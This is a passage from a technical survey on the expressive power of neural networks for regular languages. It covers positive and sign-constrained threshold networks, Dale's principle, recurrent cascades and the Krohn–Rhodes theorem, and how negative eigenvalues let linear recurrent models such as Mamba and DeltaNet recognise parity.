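| (odd′, 0) | 3/4 from 0 | 1/4 each from (odd, s1), (odd, 0), (odd, 1) |
| (odd, 0) | 1/2 from 0 | 1/2 from (odd′, 0) |
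| (odd, 1) | 4/5 from 1 | 1/5 each from (even, s0), (even, 0), (even, 1), (even′, 0) |
| Output | none | 1 each from (even, s0), (even, 0), (even, 1), (even′, 0) |

On the string 1101 the network runs as follows.

| Step | Active input neurons | Neuron that reaches its threshold | Largest sum in the other seven | Output, one step late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *start*, 1 | (odd, s1): 1/2 + 1/2 | 4/5 | silent |
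| 2 | 1 | (even, 1): 4/5 + 1/5 | 4/5 | silent, as 1 is odd |
| 3 | 0 | (even′, 0): 3/4 + 1/4 | 3/4 | active, as 11 is even |
| 4 | 1 | (odd, 1): 4/5 + 1/5 | 4/5 | active, as 110 is even |
| 5 | any | depends on the symbol | | silent, as 1101 is odd |

This network has eight state neurons, four more than Minsky's network for parity, because it adds two twins and two neurons that respond to the marked first symbol. Minsky's network needs no marker, since one of its neurons is already active at time zero.

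### One inhibitory connection per input neuron

In a one-hot code, activity in the neuron for 0 signals that the neuron for 1 is silent. Either something outside the network has to produce that signal, or the network has to produce it itself, which takes very little inhibition.

Suppose there are k input neurons, and any of them may be active together. Add one neuron that is always active. It must be an extra input neuron or have a threshold of zero, because other neurons stay silent without input. Then, for each input neuron a, add two neurons with threshold 1:

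- a copy, with a connection of weight 1 from a;
- a complement, with a connection of weight 1 from the always-active neuron and one of weight −1 from a.

The complement is active exactly when a was silent one step earlier. At every step, k of these 2k neurons are active, one from each pair, so no symbol's set of active neurons contains another's. If the input has no start marker, one more inhibitory connection can supply it. The always-active neuron excites a marker neuron and a second neuron, which silences the marker from the next step on. Everything after this first layer can be a positive network. By the theorems on positive networks, k inhibitory connections, or k + 1 without a start marker, are therefore enough to recognise every regular language over these inputs. The delay rises from one step to two.

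Ameloot and Van den Bussche suggested that inhibition would let a network test for absent input, for instance to respond to {a,b,c} only when no other input neuron is active. If d is the only other input neuron, a single neuron can do this without inhibition, using a weight of 1/4 from each of four neurons, the copies of a, b and c and the complement of d. In Šíma and Wiedermann's networks, one complement neuron could likewise replace all the negative weights from the single input neuron.

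A similar step works on Boolean circuits. "Not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", and "not (a or b)" is the same as "(not a) and (not b)". Applying these rules repeatedly moves every NOT gate back to the inputs, leaving only AND and OR gates in the rest of the circuit.

Threshold units allow the same move. Because −w·x equals w·(1 − x) − w, a connection of weight −w from a neuron can become one of weight +w from its complement if the threshold rises by w. The one-neuron flip-flop had threshold 1 and weights of 1 from itself, 1 from *set* and −1 from *reset*. With a complement line for *reset*, it has threshold 2 and three weights of 1:

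- After *set*, the sum is 2 or 3, so the neuron is active.
- After *reset*, the sum is 0 or 1, so it is silent.
- After *read*, the sum is 1 plus the neuron's old activity, so it keeps its state.

In a larger network, neurons may also inhibit one another, so the excitatory version needs their complements too. The complement of a threshold unit is also a threshold unit, and the same substitution makes its weights positive. A network of n units with weights of any sign therefore becomes an excitatory network of at most 2n units, provided that complements of the inputs are available, self-connections are allowed where the original has them, and the complements of initially silent units start active.

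This factor of two does not apply when a behaviour is monotone and the network has no complements available. Alon and Boppana's lower bounds are for circuits of AND and OR gates, which are a special case of positive networks. Extending the bounds to positive networks in general requires a way to convert threshold units into such gates. Ameloot and Van den Bussche describe a conversion from a 1994 textbook by Ian Parberry, which replaces a unit with n inputs by a circuit of polynomial size and logarithmic depth in n. The circuit adds the weights of the active inputs in binary and needs NOT gates to handle the carries, so it is not monotone even if all the weights are positive. This conversion therefore cannot be used to extend the lower bounds.

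### What one sign-constrained neuron can classify

The input code matters even for a single neuron. In *On the Classification Capability of Sign-Constrained Perceptrons*, Legenstein and Maass (2008) studied threshold units whose weights each have a fixed sign. They showed that such a unit with n inputs has a VC dimension of n, compared with n + 1 when the signs are free. This result describes the most favourable set of input patterns, and they also examined how common such sets are.

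In the least favourable case the patterns are nested, with each one containing the one before. If a neuron with no negative weights is active for one pattern, it is also active for all the larger ones, so its weights and threshold determine only which pattern is the smallest to activate it. It can therefore produce at most m + 1 of the 2ᵐ possible classifications of m nested patterns, or 11 of 1,024 for ten patterns. A neuron whose weights can be positive or negative can produce all 1,024 if the patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

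Legenstein and Maass proved that a neuron with no negative weights can classify n linearly independent patterns over n inputs in every possible way if all the patterns have the same total activity. More generally, it can do so if and only if some set of positive scaling factors, one per input, makes the totals equal.

One-hot codes meet this condition, and adding complement lines helps for the same reason. The nested patterns {a}, {a,b} and {a,b,c} have 1, 2 and 3 active lines. No neuron with only positive weights can respond to {a,b} alone, because {a,b,c} would activate it too. Adding complements gives each pattern three active lines out of six. A neuron with threshold 2 and weights of 1 from b and from the complement of c then responds only to {a,b} of the three.

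Most sets of patterns lie between these extremes, and in high dimensions they are much closer to the unfavourable one. When Legenstein and Maass drew n random patterns with values between 0 and 1, the share of sets that allowed every classification fell exponentially with n. Sparse patterns, in which most inputs are silent, did better. For random patterns of +1 and −1, earlier work they cite found that fixing the signs halves the number a neuron can store, from about 2n to about n. A neuron with fixed signs therefore usually loses more than the difference between n and n + 1. Training adds no further obstacle in this simple case, because a variant of the standard learning rule is guaranteed to find weights with the required signs whenever they exist, by a 1989 theorem of Amit, Wong and Campbell.

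### Shared inhibition and lasting activity

In networks of threshold units, activity lasts one step unless something renews it. Minsky's neurons fire only when they receive both the next symbol and a signal from a suitable previous state, so an old state disappears by itself. Biological neurons can keep one another active for much longer, and a network that stores its state this way needs a way to end the old state when a new one begins.

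In a winner-take-all network, excitatory neurons suppress one another through shared inhibition. Rutishauser and Douglas (2018), in *State dependent computation using coupled recurrent networks*, built automata from two such networks, which they call maps. Each map has many excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron, which receives excitation from all of them and inhibits them all in return. A pair of excitatory neurons, one in each map, represents each state of the automaton. The two neurons excite each other, so they stay active after the input ends.

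The neurons have no upper limit on their activity, so the strengths of excitation and inhibition have to match. A neuron excites itself with strength α and its partner with strength γ. It excites the inhibitory neuron with strength β₂ and receives inhibition of strength β₁ from it. With a threshold of T for every neuron, the activity of the stored state settles at

x = T(β₁ − 1) / (1 + β₁β₂ − α − γ).

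In one of their networks, α = 1.3, γ = 0.1, β₁ = 3, β₂ = 0.2 and T = 0.5, which gives x = 1/0.2 = 5. Excitation alone would feed back 1.4 times the current activity, so a strong enough input would make the activity grow without limit. Inhibition subtracts 0.6 times the activity, and its threshold keeps the state from dying out.

Each transition between states has its own additional neuron, which becomes active only when the old state and the right input symbol are both present. It then excites the neuron for the new state, which wins the competition, and the shared inhibition suppresses the neuron for the old state. The number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of states plus the number of transitions.

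The first example was a two-state automaton in which the symbol *a* swaps the states, as 1 does in parity. Rutishauser and Douglas then generated random automata with up to 40 states and ran 100 random strings through each. The networks processed every string correctly. A four-state network tolerated output noise of 8% of its normal activity, or noise of about 10% on all its weights. Beyond those levels, accuracy fell quickly to chance.

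These automata need inhibition to limit activity and to end old states. They don't need it to detect silence, because each symbol has its own input line. *Neuromorphic electronic circuits for building autonomous cognitive systems* (2014) reports the same switching between states in electronic neurons. A group of neurons stayed active after a 500-millisecond input ended and fell silent when an input to a second group started half a second later.

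Some networks hold a state with inhibition alone. *Discrete Event System Modeling of Neuromorphic Circuits* (2025) covers neurons that fire by themselves when inhibition ends, which is called post-inhibitory rebound. It shows that N such neurons in a winner-take-all network, with no excitatory connections between them, behave like an automaton with N + 1 states, one for each neuron firing and one in which all are idle.

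### Networks in which each neuron has one sign

Real neurons usually either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, a rule known as Dale's principle. A network that obeys it can have negative weights, but all the outgoing weights of a neuron must have the same sign. The complement construction breaks this rule, because each input neuron excites its copy and inhibits its complement. To fix this, each input neuron can instead excite an extra inhibitory neuron, which inhibits the complement. The copies and the start marker then need one more relay step to stay in time with the complements. Networks that obey Dale's principle can therefore recognise every regular language over k input neurons with a start marker, using k inhibitory neurons and a delay of three steps. Since a solution exists whenever the network is large enough, any difficulty in training such a network on a regular language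 must have another cause.

The principle rules out most wiring diagrams of a given size. If each connection among 15 neurons can be excitatory, inhibitory or absent, a neuron has 3¹⁴ possible patterns of outgoing connections, but only 2¹⁵ − 1 of them don't mix the two signs. Across all 15 neurons, this reduces the number of diagrams by a factor of about 10³². Even so, *The computational and learning benefits of Daleian neural networks* reports that networks under this constraint can closely approximate the computations of unconstrained ones and are more robust to noise in their connections.

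Training has been harder. Li, Cornford and colleagues, in *Learning better with Dale's Law*, note that just dividing a standard network's units into excitatory and inhibitory ones impairs learning, though a different architecture performed well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, blame earlier designs for fixing each neuron's sign before training and for often using initial weights too large for stable training. Their own design, EISep, uses smaller initial weights and lets training set each neuron's sign.

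They trained networks of 64 neurons on 20 tasks from neuroscience, such as choosing the stronger of two noisy signals or remembering a signal through a delay.

| Network | Mean accuracy | Mean accuracy with EISep's method of setting initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| EISep | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| No sign constraint | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| Earlier designs under Dale's principle (five versions) | 61% to 83% | 62% to 86% |

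EISep avoided the loss of accuracy seen in earlier designs, but it was no more accurate than an unconstrained network with equally well-chosen initial weights. The constraint made more difference in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards and training is less stable. There EISep got higher rewards than the unconstrained network, and fixing its signs in advance severely reduced its rewards. A variant that learned a separate sign for every connection could represent more networks, but it did worse than EISep on all the main tests.

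When trained to choose between two signals, EISep formed two groups of neurons, with mostly excitatory connections within each group and mostly inhibitory ones between them. This is a winner-take-all circuit like those that Rutishauser and Douglas designed by hand. The unconstrained network solved the task without such a clear division.

EISep had much less of an advantage over the unconstrained network on adding marked numbers in a sequence, sorting five numbers and reading handwritten digits row by row. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on these tasks is already stable, so the constraint helps little while still limiting what a network of fixed size can represent. All three tasks use fixed-length sequences of 5 to 28 steps, so they do not test whether a trained network keeps an automaton's states apart on longer strings.

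## 1995 to 2024: networks without loops between neurons, and the sign of the self-connection

In a cascade, the only loops are the connections from neurons to themselves, so each neuron's long-term memory depends on a single weight, whose sign affects which languages the network can recognise. All the other weights may have any sign, whereas positive networks allow no inhibition.

### A network that grows one neuron at a time

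Cascades entered this literature through a training method that Fahlman proposed in 1990 in *The Recurrent Cascade-Correlation Architecture*. The method starts with no hidden neurons and adds them one by one. At each stage it trains a pool of candidates, keeps the one whose activity correlates best with the network's remaining error, and freezes its incoming weights. A frozen neuron cannot receive connections from later neurons, so no loops can form between neurons. Fahlman gave every neuron a connection to itself so that the network could hold information indefinitely.

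Fahlman already saw that the sign of a neuron's self-connection mattered. A neuron with a strongly positive self-connection acts as a flip-flop and keeps its state until other inputs change it. One with a negative self-connection tends to alternate between positive and negative values.

The method did well on its first tests. In one, the network had to predict which letters could come next in strings generated by a small automaton called the Reber grammar. It learned this with two hidden neurons in nine of ten trials, and with three in the tenth. In a harder version, the network also had to remember an early letter while it read a clause of any length. Three of six runs gave perfect results, with seven to nine hidden neurons. A standard recurrent network with 15 hidden neurons had failed to learn this task from 250,000 strings. The method also learned the Morse code for all 26 letters in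 each of ten trials.

None of these tasks requires counting, so the tests could not show what cascades are unable to do. In the Reber grammar, the last two letters determine what may follow. The harder version adds one bit to remember, which a flip-flop can store. The Morse alphabet is a finite list of patterns.

### Cycles that a cascade cannot follow

Giles, Chen and Sun (1995), in *Constructive Learning Of Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that when the input is constant, the output of a network built by this method can alternate between two values but cannot go through a longer cycle, however many neurons the network has. It therefore cannot count symbols modulo three. In their experiments the network also failed to learn parity, and they could not explain why. They proposed another method that adds neurons during training but keeps all the connections between them, and it learned many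 of the languages that cascades could not.

Kremer gave the explanation for parity in *Finite State Automata that Recurrent Cascade-Correlation Cannot Represent*, also in 1995. Kremer considered inputs that repeat every p steps and asked how often the network's state can repeat.

The proof goes through the neurons one at a time. A neuron's new value is α(w·x + v), where x is its old value, w its self-connection, v the signal from the input and earlier neurons, and α an increasing function with a limited range. If w is positive, a higher old value leads to a higher new value, so a higher value at the start of a round of p steps leads to a higher value at the end. If the neuron ends the first round higher than it started, it therefore ends each later round higher than the one before. These end values keep rising but cannot exceed the upper limit of α, so they settle. The same argument works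 if they fall. In the long run, the neuron repeats every p steps or more often.

If w is negative, each step reverses the order, so a higher old value leads to a lower new one. When p is even, the reversals cancel out and the argument above still applies. When p is odd, it takes two rounds of p steps to restore the order, so the neuron may need 2p steps to repeat.

Once a neuron has doubled the period from p to 2p, the period is even, so no later neuron can lengthen it further. The period of the whole network therefore divides p if p is even, and 2p if p is odd.

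| Task | Repeated input | Period of the input | Longest period a cascade can have | Period the task requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the length even? | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Count symbols modulo three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Parity | 01 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

On the input 010101…, the parity automaton cycles through the states *even*, *odd*, *odd*, *even*. No cascade of these neurons can reproduce this four-step cycle, even with negative self-connections.

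Kremer also gave a shorter argument that a cascade cannot recognise parity. A neuron with a negative self-connection can produce 0101… from a constant input. Feeding its output to a cascade that recognised parity would create a larger cascade with a period of four under constant input. Giles and colleagues had already ruled out such a period.

Kremer left open whether cascades can represent all the automata that pass this test.

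### Every automaton as a cascade of simple parts

The Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 makes it possible to say what cascades can do. It concerns cascades of automata, in which each automaton reads the input together with the states of the earlier ones. The theorem has two parts:

- A cascade of flip-flops and simple groups can simulate any finite automaton.
- If the automaton never counts, flip-flops are enough.

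A group is a set of permutations that includes the combination of any two of its members and the reverse of each one. A simple group does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number does not break down into smaller factors. Counting modulo a prime number gives a simple group, but counting modulo four breaks down into two parity counters, with the second changing state whenever the first returns to zero. The converse of the second part also holds, so a cascade of flip-flops cannot do modular counting.

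The language `(01)*` illustrates the star-free case. Two flip-flops, A and B, are enough to recognise it.

- A stores the latest symbol. A 1 sets it and a 0 resets it. It starts *high*, as if the last symbol had been a 1.
- B records errors. It starts *low*, and a symbol sets it if it is the same as the one stored in A. Otherwise B receives *read*.

The cascade accepts if A is *high* and B is *low*, which means the symbols have alternated, starting with 0 and ending with 1. The connection between A and B runs only from A to B.

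### One neuron as a flip-flop

Knorozova and Ronca connected this theory to neural networks in 2023. They asked which of the Krohn–Rhodes parts a single neuron can implement.

A neuron with value x, either −1 (*low*) or +1 (*high*), updates by the rule x ← sign(w·x + v). Its self-connection w must be positive, but the feedforward network that computes v can have weights of any sign. The neuron is a flip-flop if each command puts v in the interval for that command. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the safety margin.

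| Command | Interval for v | With w = 1 and a = 0.5 | Sum w·x + v if the neuron was low | Sum if it was high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *reset* | v ≤ −w(1 + a) | v ≤ −1.5 | −2.5 or less | −0.5 or less |
| *read* | −w(1 − a) ≤ v ≤ w(1 − a) | −0.5 ≤ v ≤ 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| *set* | v ≥ w(1 + a) | v ≥ 1.5 | 0.5 or more | 2.5 or more |

The sum is always at least 0.5 away from zero. Increasing a keeps the sum further from zero but narrows the interval for *read*. Because the intervals have some width, the feedforward network only has to compute v approximately.

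Two such neurons with w = 1 can recognise `(01)*`. Neuron A receives v = 2 for the symbol 1 and v = −2 for the symbol 0. Neuron B receives v = 2 if the symbol matches A's old state, and v = 0 otherwise. On the string 0110 they behave as follows.

| Symbol | v for A | New value of A | v for B | New value of B | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | +1 | | −1 | yes |
| 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | no |
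| 1 | 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | +1 | 2 | +1 | no |
| 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | no |

To check whether the symbol matches A's state, the feedforward network needs negative weights, which this restriction permits.

A neuron with the smooth function tanh can also be a flip-flop, but only if its self-connection is greater than 1. Otherwise its two states converge, as they did in Omlin and Giles's networks when H was 4 or less. The limit is 1 rather than 4 because tanh is four times as steep at its centre as the logistic function.

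For tanh, *low* and *high* are ranges of values instead of single points. With w = 2, for example, Knorozova and Ronca's conditions allow *high* to be any value from 0.71 to 1, and *low* any value from −1 to −0.71. An input of 2.89 sets the neuron, −2.89 resets it, and anything between −0.53 and 0.53 leaves its state unchanged. This last range narrows as the self-connection weakens, from about ±2.15 when w = 4 to about ±0.02 when w = 1.1.

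### Positive self-connections give the star-free languages

Knorozova and Ronca proved that, among the regular languages, cascades of sign or tanh neurons with positive self-connections recognise exactly the star-free ones. They state the result for functions that give an output after every symbol. A language is the special case in which the output is accept or reject.

One half of the theorem follows from the construction above. By Krohn–Rhodes, a cascade of flip-flops can simulate any automaton that never counts. Each neuron implements one flip-flop, and feedforward networks compute the commands to the flip-flops and the final output.

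The other half of the result is that these cascades cannot count. If the network keeps receiving the same symbol, the value of its first neuron settles, as in Kremer's proof. The second neuron's input then settles, and Knorozova and Ronca show that its value must settle too. The same argument applies to each later neuron in turn, so the whole state converges to a single point. But a parity automaton changes state at every step while it reads ones. The network's output depends continuously on its state, so it cannot keep switching between two answers while the state converges.

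The published proof wrongly assumes that every automaton that counts has a single symbol that keeps changing its state when repeated. This is true of parity, but not of `(0101)*`, whose automaton counts copies of 01 modulo two. Repeating 0 or 1 alone leads only to permanent rejection. The theorem still holds, because Kremer's argument covers repeated strings as well as repeated symbols. With positive self-connections, the network's state after each further copy of 01 also settles, so the network cannot distinguish even numbers of copies from odd ones.

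Such partial counting, in which a string permutes some of the states while others merge, is common even in small systems. *"More Is Different" in Neural Circuits* (2026) analysed nine finite-state models of neural circuits with features such as inhibition, competition and feedback. In eight of them, no input rearranges all the states without merging any, but seven of the nine count within some subset of their states.

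The star-free languages are useful despite this limit, because they are the languages that linear temporal logic can define on finite sequences, and engineers use this logic to specify how systems should behave over time. A typical formula says that p has held ever since q last occurred. This formula works as a flip-flop that is set when q occurs, keeps its state when only p holds, and resets when neither does. Knorozova and Ronca argue that cascades suit such patterns because they have about half as many connections as fully connected networks and should therefore need fewer training examples.

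### Loops between neurons bring counting back

If neurons can form loops with one another, positive self-connections no longer prevent counting. Knorozova and Ronca proved that networks of flip-flop neurons with such loops can implement every regular function. Their proof uses Letichevsky's theorem that flip-flops alone can simulate any automaton if they can receive one another's states as input.

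Parity takes two neurons, A and B, which always have the same value. Both have a self-connection of 1. When the symbol is 0, each receives v = 0 and keeps its state. When the symbol is 1, each receives −2 times the other neuron's old value. If both are at +1, the sum for each is 1 − 2 = −1, so both switch to −1. At the next symbol 1, the sum is −1 + 2 = 1, and both switch back.

Each neuron here inhibits itself through its partner. A rule about direct self-connections does not exclude this, but the cascade structure does, because the later neuron cannot influence the earlier one.

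### Symbols that change nothing

The 2023 theorem establishes which regular languages these cascades recognise, but a tanh neuron can take infinitely many values, so a cascade might also recognise some languages that are not regular. Knorozova and Ronca (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity*, ruled this out for languages with an identity element, a symbol that can appear anywhere in a string, any number of times, without affecting whether the string belongs to the language. The identity element is *read* in the flip-flop language and 0 in parity. For a robot moving around a grid, it could be the report that the robot has not moved.

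The proof considers a network reading a long run of identity symbols. Each neuron's value approaches a resting value, a solution of x = tanh(w·x + v). For a positive w and a fixed v, this equation has at most three solutions, since the tanh curve crosses the line y = x at most three times. The run erases everything about the neuron's earlier value except which resting value it approaches. Because identity symbols cannot change the answer, the erased information was not needed to determine it.

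A three-state automaton can therefore replace each neuron, and a cascade of n neurons can do no more than an automaton with 3ⁿ states. For example, an automaton needs 18 states to check whether a bit string contains exactly 16 ones, one for each count from 0 to 16 and one for any larger count. Since two neurons give at most nine states, a cascade for this language needs at least three neurons.

The theorem also excludes tasks that need unlimited memory. Suppose a network reads a sequence of steps of +1, −1 and 0 and must give the sign of their sum. Because 0 is an identity element and no finite automaton can do this task, no cascade with positive self-connections can do it either, but a saturated LSTM can keep the count.

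The question is open for languages without an identity element. For example, the strings of n zeros followed by n ones form a non-regular language, but the 2024 theorem does not apply to it because no symbol can be added anywhere in a string without affecting whether the string belongs to the language.

### Negative self-connections

A single neuron with a negative self-connection can recognise a language that is not star-free, such as the strings of even length. With w = −1 and a = 0.5, the intervals for *set* and *reset* are the same as before, at v ≥ 1.5 and v ≤ −1.5, but an input between −0.5 and 0.5 reverses the neuron's state instead of preserving it. If the neuron receives v = 0 at every step, it alternates between −1 and +1, so its state shows whether the number of symbols read so far is even. A tanh neuron behaves the same way if its self-connection is below −1.

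With a negative self-weight w, the neuron can reverse its state but can no longer keep it. Parity requires both, since a 1 must reverse the state and a 0 must preserve it. Knorozova and Ronca conjectured that no sign or tanh neuron can do both. This is easy to show for a single sign neuron. If w is positive, raising the old value can never lower the new one, so no input swaps the two states. If w is negative, raising the old value can never raise the new one, so no input preserves both states. Kremer's theorem shows that a cascade combining the two kinds of neuron cannot recognise parity either.

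In 2024 Knorozova and Ronca wrote that nobody had precisely described what cascades can recognise when self-connections may be negative, and no later paper appears to have done so. For regular languages, however, the answer follows from Kremer's theorem and the flip-flop construction. A cascade of sign or tanh neurons with self-connections of either sign can recognise a regular language if and only if no string of even length makes the language's minimal automaton count.

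The condition is necessary because, by Kremer's argument, the network's state settles when a string of even length keeps repeating. To see that it is also sufficient, build the cascade in three parts:

1. One neuron with a negative self-connection alternates at every step, marking odd and even steps.
2. A group of flip-flops stores the latest symbol.
3. The remaining flip-flops simulate the automaton two symbols at a time. They keep their states at odd steps. At even steps they update, using the stored symbol and the current one together.

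An automaton that reads its input in pairs of symbols processes only strings of even length. If no such string, when repeated, makes the automaton cycle through two or more states, the Krohn–Rhodes theorem guarantees that flip-flops can simulate it. At odd steps, the output network computes the effect of the last, unpaired symbol.

This also answers Kremer's question for cascades of this kind, since every automaton that passes the test has a cascade that recognises the same language. In effect, a negative self-connection adds only the ability to tell whether the number of steps so far is odd or even. That is enough to recognise `(11)*`, which consists of the even-length strings of ones, but not parity, because the parity automaton counts repetitions of 01, which has even length. It is also not enough for `(00110011)*`, which a network with symmetric weights can recognise.

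If a regular language has an identity element, negative self-connections do not help a cascade recognise it. Adding one identity symbol to an odd-length string that makes the automaton count gives an even-length string with the same effect, so a cascade cannot recognise the language. In parity, for example, the strings 1 and 10 both make the automaton count. A clock that marks odd and even steps does not help count events when any number of empty steps may come between them.

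### Letting the input choose the sign

A single neuron can recognise parity if the input multiplies the neuron's previous value instead of being added to it. Knorozova and Ronca call this a second-order neuron, with the update x ← sign(w·x·v). With w = 1, an input of v = 1 preserves the state and v = −1 reverses it, so the neuron can track parity if the symbol 0 is encoded as v = 1 and the symbol 1 as v = −1. The input in effect sets the sign of the self-connection at each step.

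The same works with tanh. Suppose w = 2 and the neuron's value has a magnitude of at least 0.77. Then any v of 0.66 or more preserves the value's sign, and any v of −0.66 or less reverses it. In both cases, the magnitude stays at least 0.76.

In Krohn–Rhodes terms, this neuron implements the two-element group, the smallest simple group. A cascade of flip-flops with such neurons added can count modulo any power of two. To recognise every regular language, a cascade would also need neurons for the other simple groups, and Knorozova and Ronca did not construct any.

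Neurons with only two values cannot fill this gap, whatever their update rule. In *RCC Cannot Compute Certain FSA, Even with Arbitrary Transfer Functions* (1997), Ring studied cascades in which a neuron may have any update rule but only a fixed number of values. A two-valued neuron with a suitable rule can compute parity. But no cascade of two-valued neurons can follow a three-state automaton in which each symbol swaps two states, because successive swaps can also cycle through all three. Ring argued that the result matters for smooth neurons too, since under constant input a sigmoid neuron ends up at one value or alternates between two.

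Nowak and colleagues point out that the stacked layers of deep recurrent models also form a cascade, so the same algebra applies to linear recurrent networks. *Yggdrasil* (2026) cites a matching result that linear recurrent networks with non-negative gates and finite precision recognise exactly the star-free languages.

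## 2024 to 2026: negative eigenvalues in linear recurrent networks

A second-order neuron can recognise parity because the input sets the sign of its self-connection. In most recent linear recurrent networks, each input symbol chooses the matrix that multiplies the old state, so a state of one number should be enough to track parity if the network multiplies it by −1 for each 1 and by 1 for each 0. The networks in use in 2024 could not do this because their designers had chosen formulas that never produce a negative factor.

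### Why language models returned to recurrence

A transformer processes each token, a word or piece of a word, by comparing it with every earlier one. The total computation grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to keep a record of everything it has read. A recurrent network does the same amount of work for every token and keeps a state of fixed size. But older recurrent networks such as the LSTM are slow to train, because they have to compute their states one after another and so cannot make full use of hardware that can do thousands of calculations at once.

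Linear updates remove this bottleneck. Suppose one step turns h into a₁h + b₁ and the next multiplies by a₂ and adds b₂. Together they turn h into a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form as a single step. The hardware can therefore merge steps into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, so merging 1,024 steps takes only ten rounds. A method called parallel scan also recovers all the intermediate states, in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the length. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a non-linear function such as tanh rules this method out. Two tanh updates in a row do not reduce to a single tanh update.

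When the state is a vector, merging two steps means multiplying two matrices. For a state of 128 numbers, this takes about two million multiplications if the matrices are full, but 128 if they are diagonal. Many early designs therefore used diagonal matrices.

### Why the factors stayed at zero or above

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, descends from models of physical systems in continuous time. In such a system, a quantity that decays at a constant rate shrinks by a factor of exp(−rate × time). Mamba multiplies its old state by factors of this form and computes the time from each token, so that a long time erases the state and a short one preserves it. Every factor lies between 0 and 1.

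DeltaNet, proposed by Imanol Schlag and colleagues in 2021, treats the state H as a memory that stores a value v under a key k, where k is a vector of length 1. Its update is

H ← H − b k(kᵀH − vᵀ) = (I − b k kᵀ) H + b k vᵀ.

Here kᵀH is the value now stored under k, and the update moves it a fraction b of the way towards v. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one step of gradient descent on the memory's squared error. With b = 1 the new value replaces the old one. There is little reason to go further if the aim is to store v, since b = 2 overshoots v by as much as the old value fell short of it. DeltaNet keeps b between 0 and 1 by computing it with a sigmoid function. The matrix I − b k kᵀ multiplies the direction k by 1 − b and leaves every direction at right angles to k unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 1 − b and 1, and neither is negative. Gated DeltaNet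 also multiplies this matrix by a decay factor between 0 and 1.

Keeping the eigenvalues between 0 and 1 also stops the state from growing without limit over a long text, but a range from −1 to 1 would have done this equally well.

### The one operation that non-negative factors exclude

In one example, the state h is either −1 or +1, and each input symbol sets both a and c in the update h ← a·h + c.

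| Operation | a | c |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the bit | 1 | 0 |
| Set it to +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reset it to −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reverse it | −1 | 0 |

These are all the functions from two states to two states, so one such unit can simulate any two-state automaton. Only reversal needs a negative factor, so a unit whose factor a is never negative can act as a flip-flop but not as a parity counter.

Sarrof and colleagues proved that this holds for whole networks. With finite precision, diagonal networks with non-negative factors recognise a regular language if and only if it is star-free. To show that these networks can recognise every star-free language, they built a layer that stores the latest symbol from a chosen set. The layer encodes the symbol in binary, multiplying the old state by 0 when a symbol from the set arrives and by 1 otherwise. Stacking these layers forms a cascade of flip-flops, and such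 cascades can recognise every star-free language.

*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) proves the positive half differently, using one layer for each part of a temporal-logic formula. Each layer computes whether its part is true at each position in the string.

The negative half follows from how the state behaves on a long run of ones. The next table shows this for a single state that starts at 0 and has c = 1.

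| Factor a | State after one to five ones | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375 | settles at 2 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | grows steadily |
| 2 | 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 | grows exponentially |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | alternates |

The count in the second row shows whether the number of ones is odd, but storing a count of up to t takes about log₂ t bits, so no fixed number of bits is enough. Sarrof and colleagues, however, allow the whole-number part of a state to grow without limit. Their proof relies on another feature of real networks, which rescale each layer's output to a standard size before passing it on. After rescaling, the entries that grow fastest settle at fixed values and the others shrink to zero.

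The output of the first layer therefore settles, and so does the output of each later layer, as in a cascade with positive self-connections. With finite precision, these outputs eventually stop changing, so the network gives the same answer for every longer run of ones. It therefore cannot recognise parity or `(11)*`, the language of even-length strings of ones. The same reasoning applies to languages that count repetitions of a longer string if the state is compared after each full repetition, because a product of non-negative factors is never negative.

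### Mixing the coordinates is not enough

DeltaNet's transition matrices are not diagonal and can mix the coordinates of the state, so the proof for diagonal networks does not cover them. Grazzi and colleagues extended the proof, showing that a finite-precision linear recurrent network of any depth can recognise parity only if some layer has a transition matrix with a negative or non-real eigenvalue.

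On a run of n ones, a layer multiplies its state by the same matrix A n times. In suitable coordinates, the entries of Aⁿ are made up of terms λⁿ, one for each eigenvalue λ, some multiplied by a power of n. If every λ is a non-negative real number, each of these terms eventually shrinks, grows or stays constant, so the state cannot keep alternating.

A non-real eigenvalue can also take the place of a negative one. The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) rotates a vector by 90 degrees and has eigenvalues i and −i. If a network applies this rotation to its state each time it reads a 1, the state returns to its starting point after four ones. The state therefore tracks the number of ones modulo four, which determines whether that number is odd.

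The proof assumes exact multiplication, and rounding can create exceptions. The theorem also rules out fewer languages than its counterpart for diagonal matrices. It shows that networks with non-negative eigenvalues cannot recognise parity or `(11)*`, but it does not show that those with non-diagonal matrices can recognise only star-free languages.

### One layer needs both properties

S4D, an older diagonal design, allows negative and complex factors but uses the same ones for every symbol. Mamba's factors depend on the symbol but are never negative. In *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs*, Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) asked whether a stack of both kinds of layer could recognise parity by combining these properties.

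Such a stack can track the parity of a run of ones, because an S4D layer with factor −1 alternates at every step. The earlier proofs depend on that input, so they do not apply. Khavari and colleagues used 010101… instead. Each repetition of 01 multiplies a Mamba state by the product of two non-negative factors, which is non-negative, and the S4D state by (−1)² = 1. Neither state therefore alternates from one repetition to the next, although the parity does.

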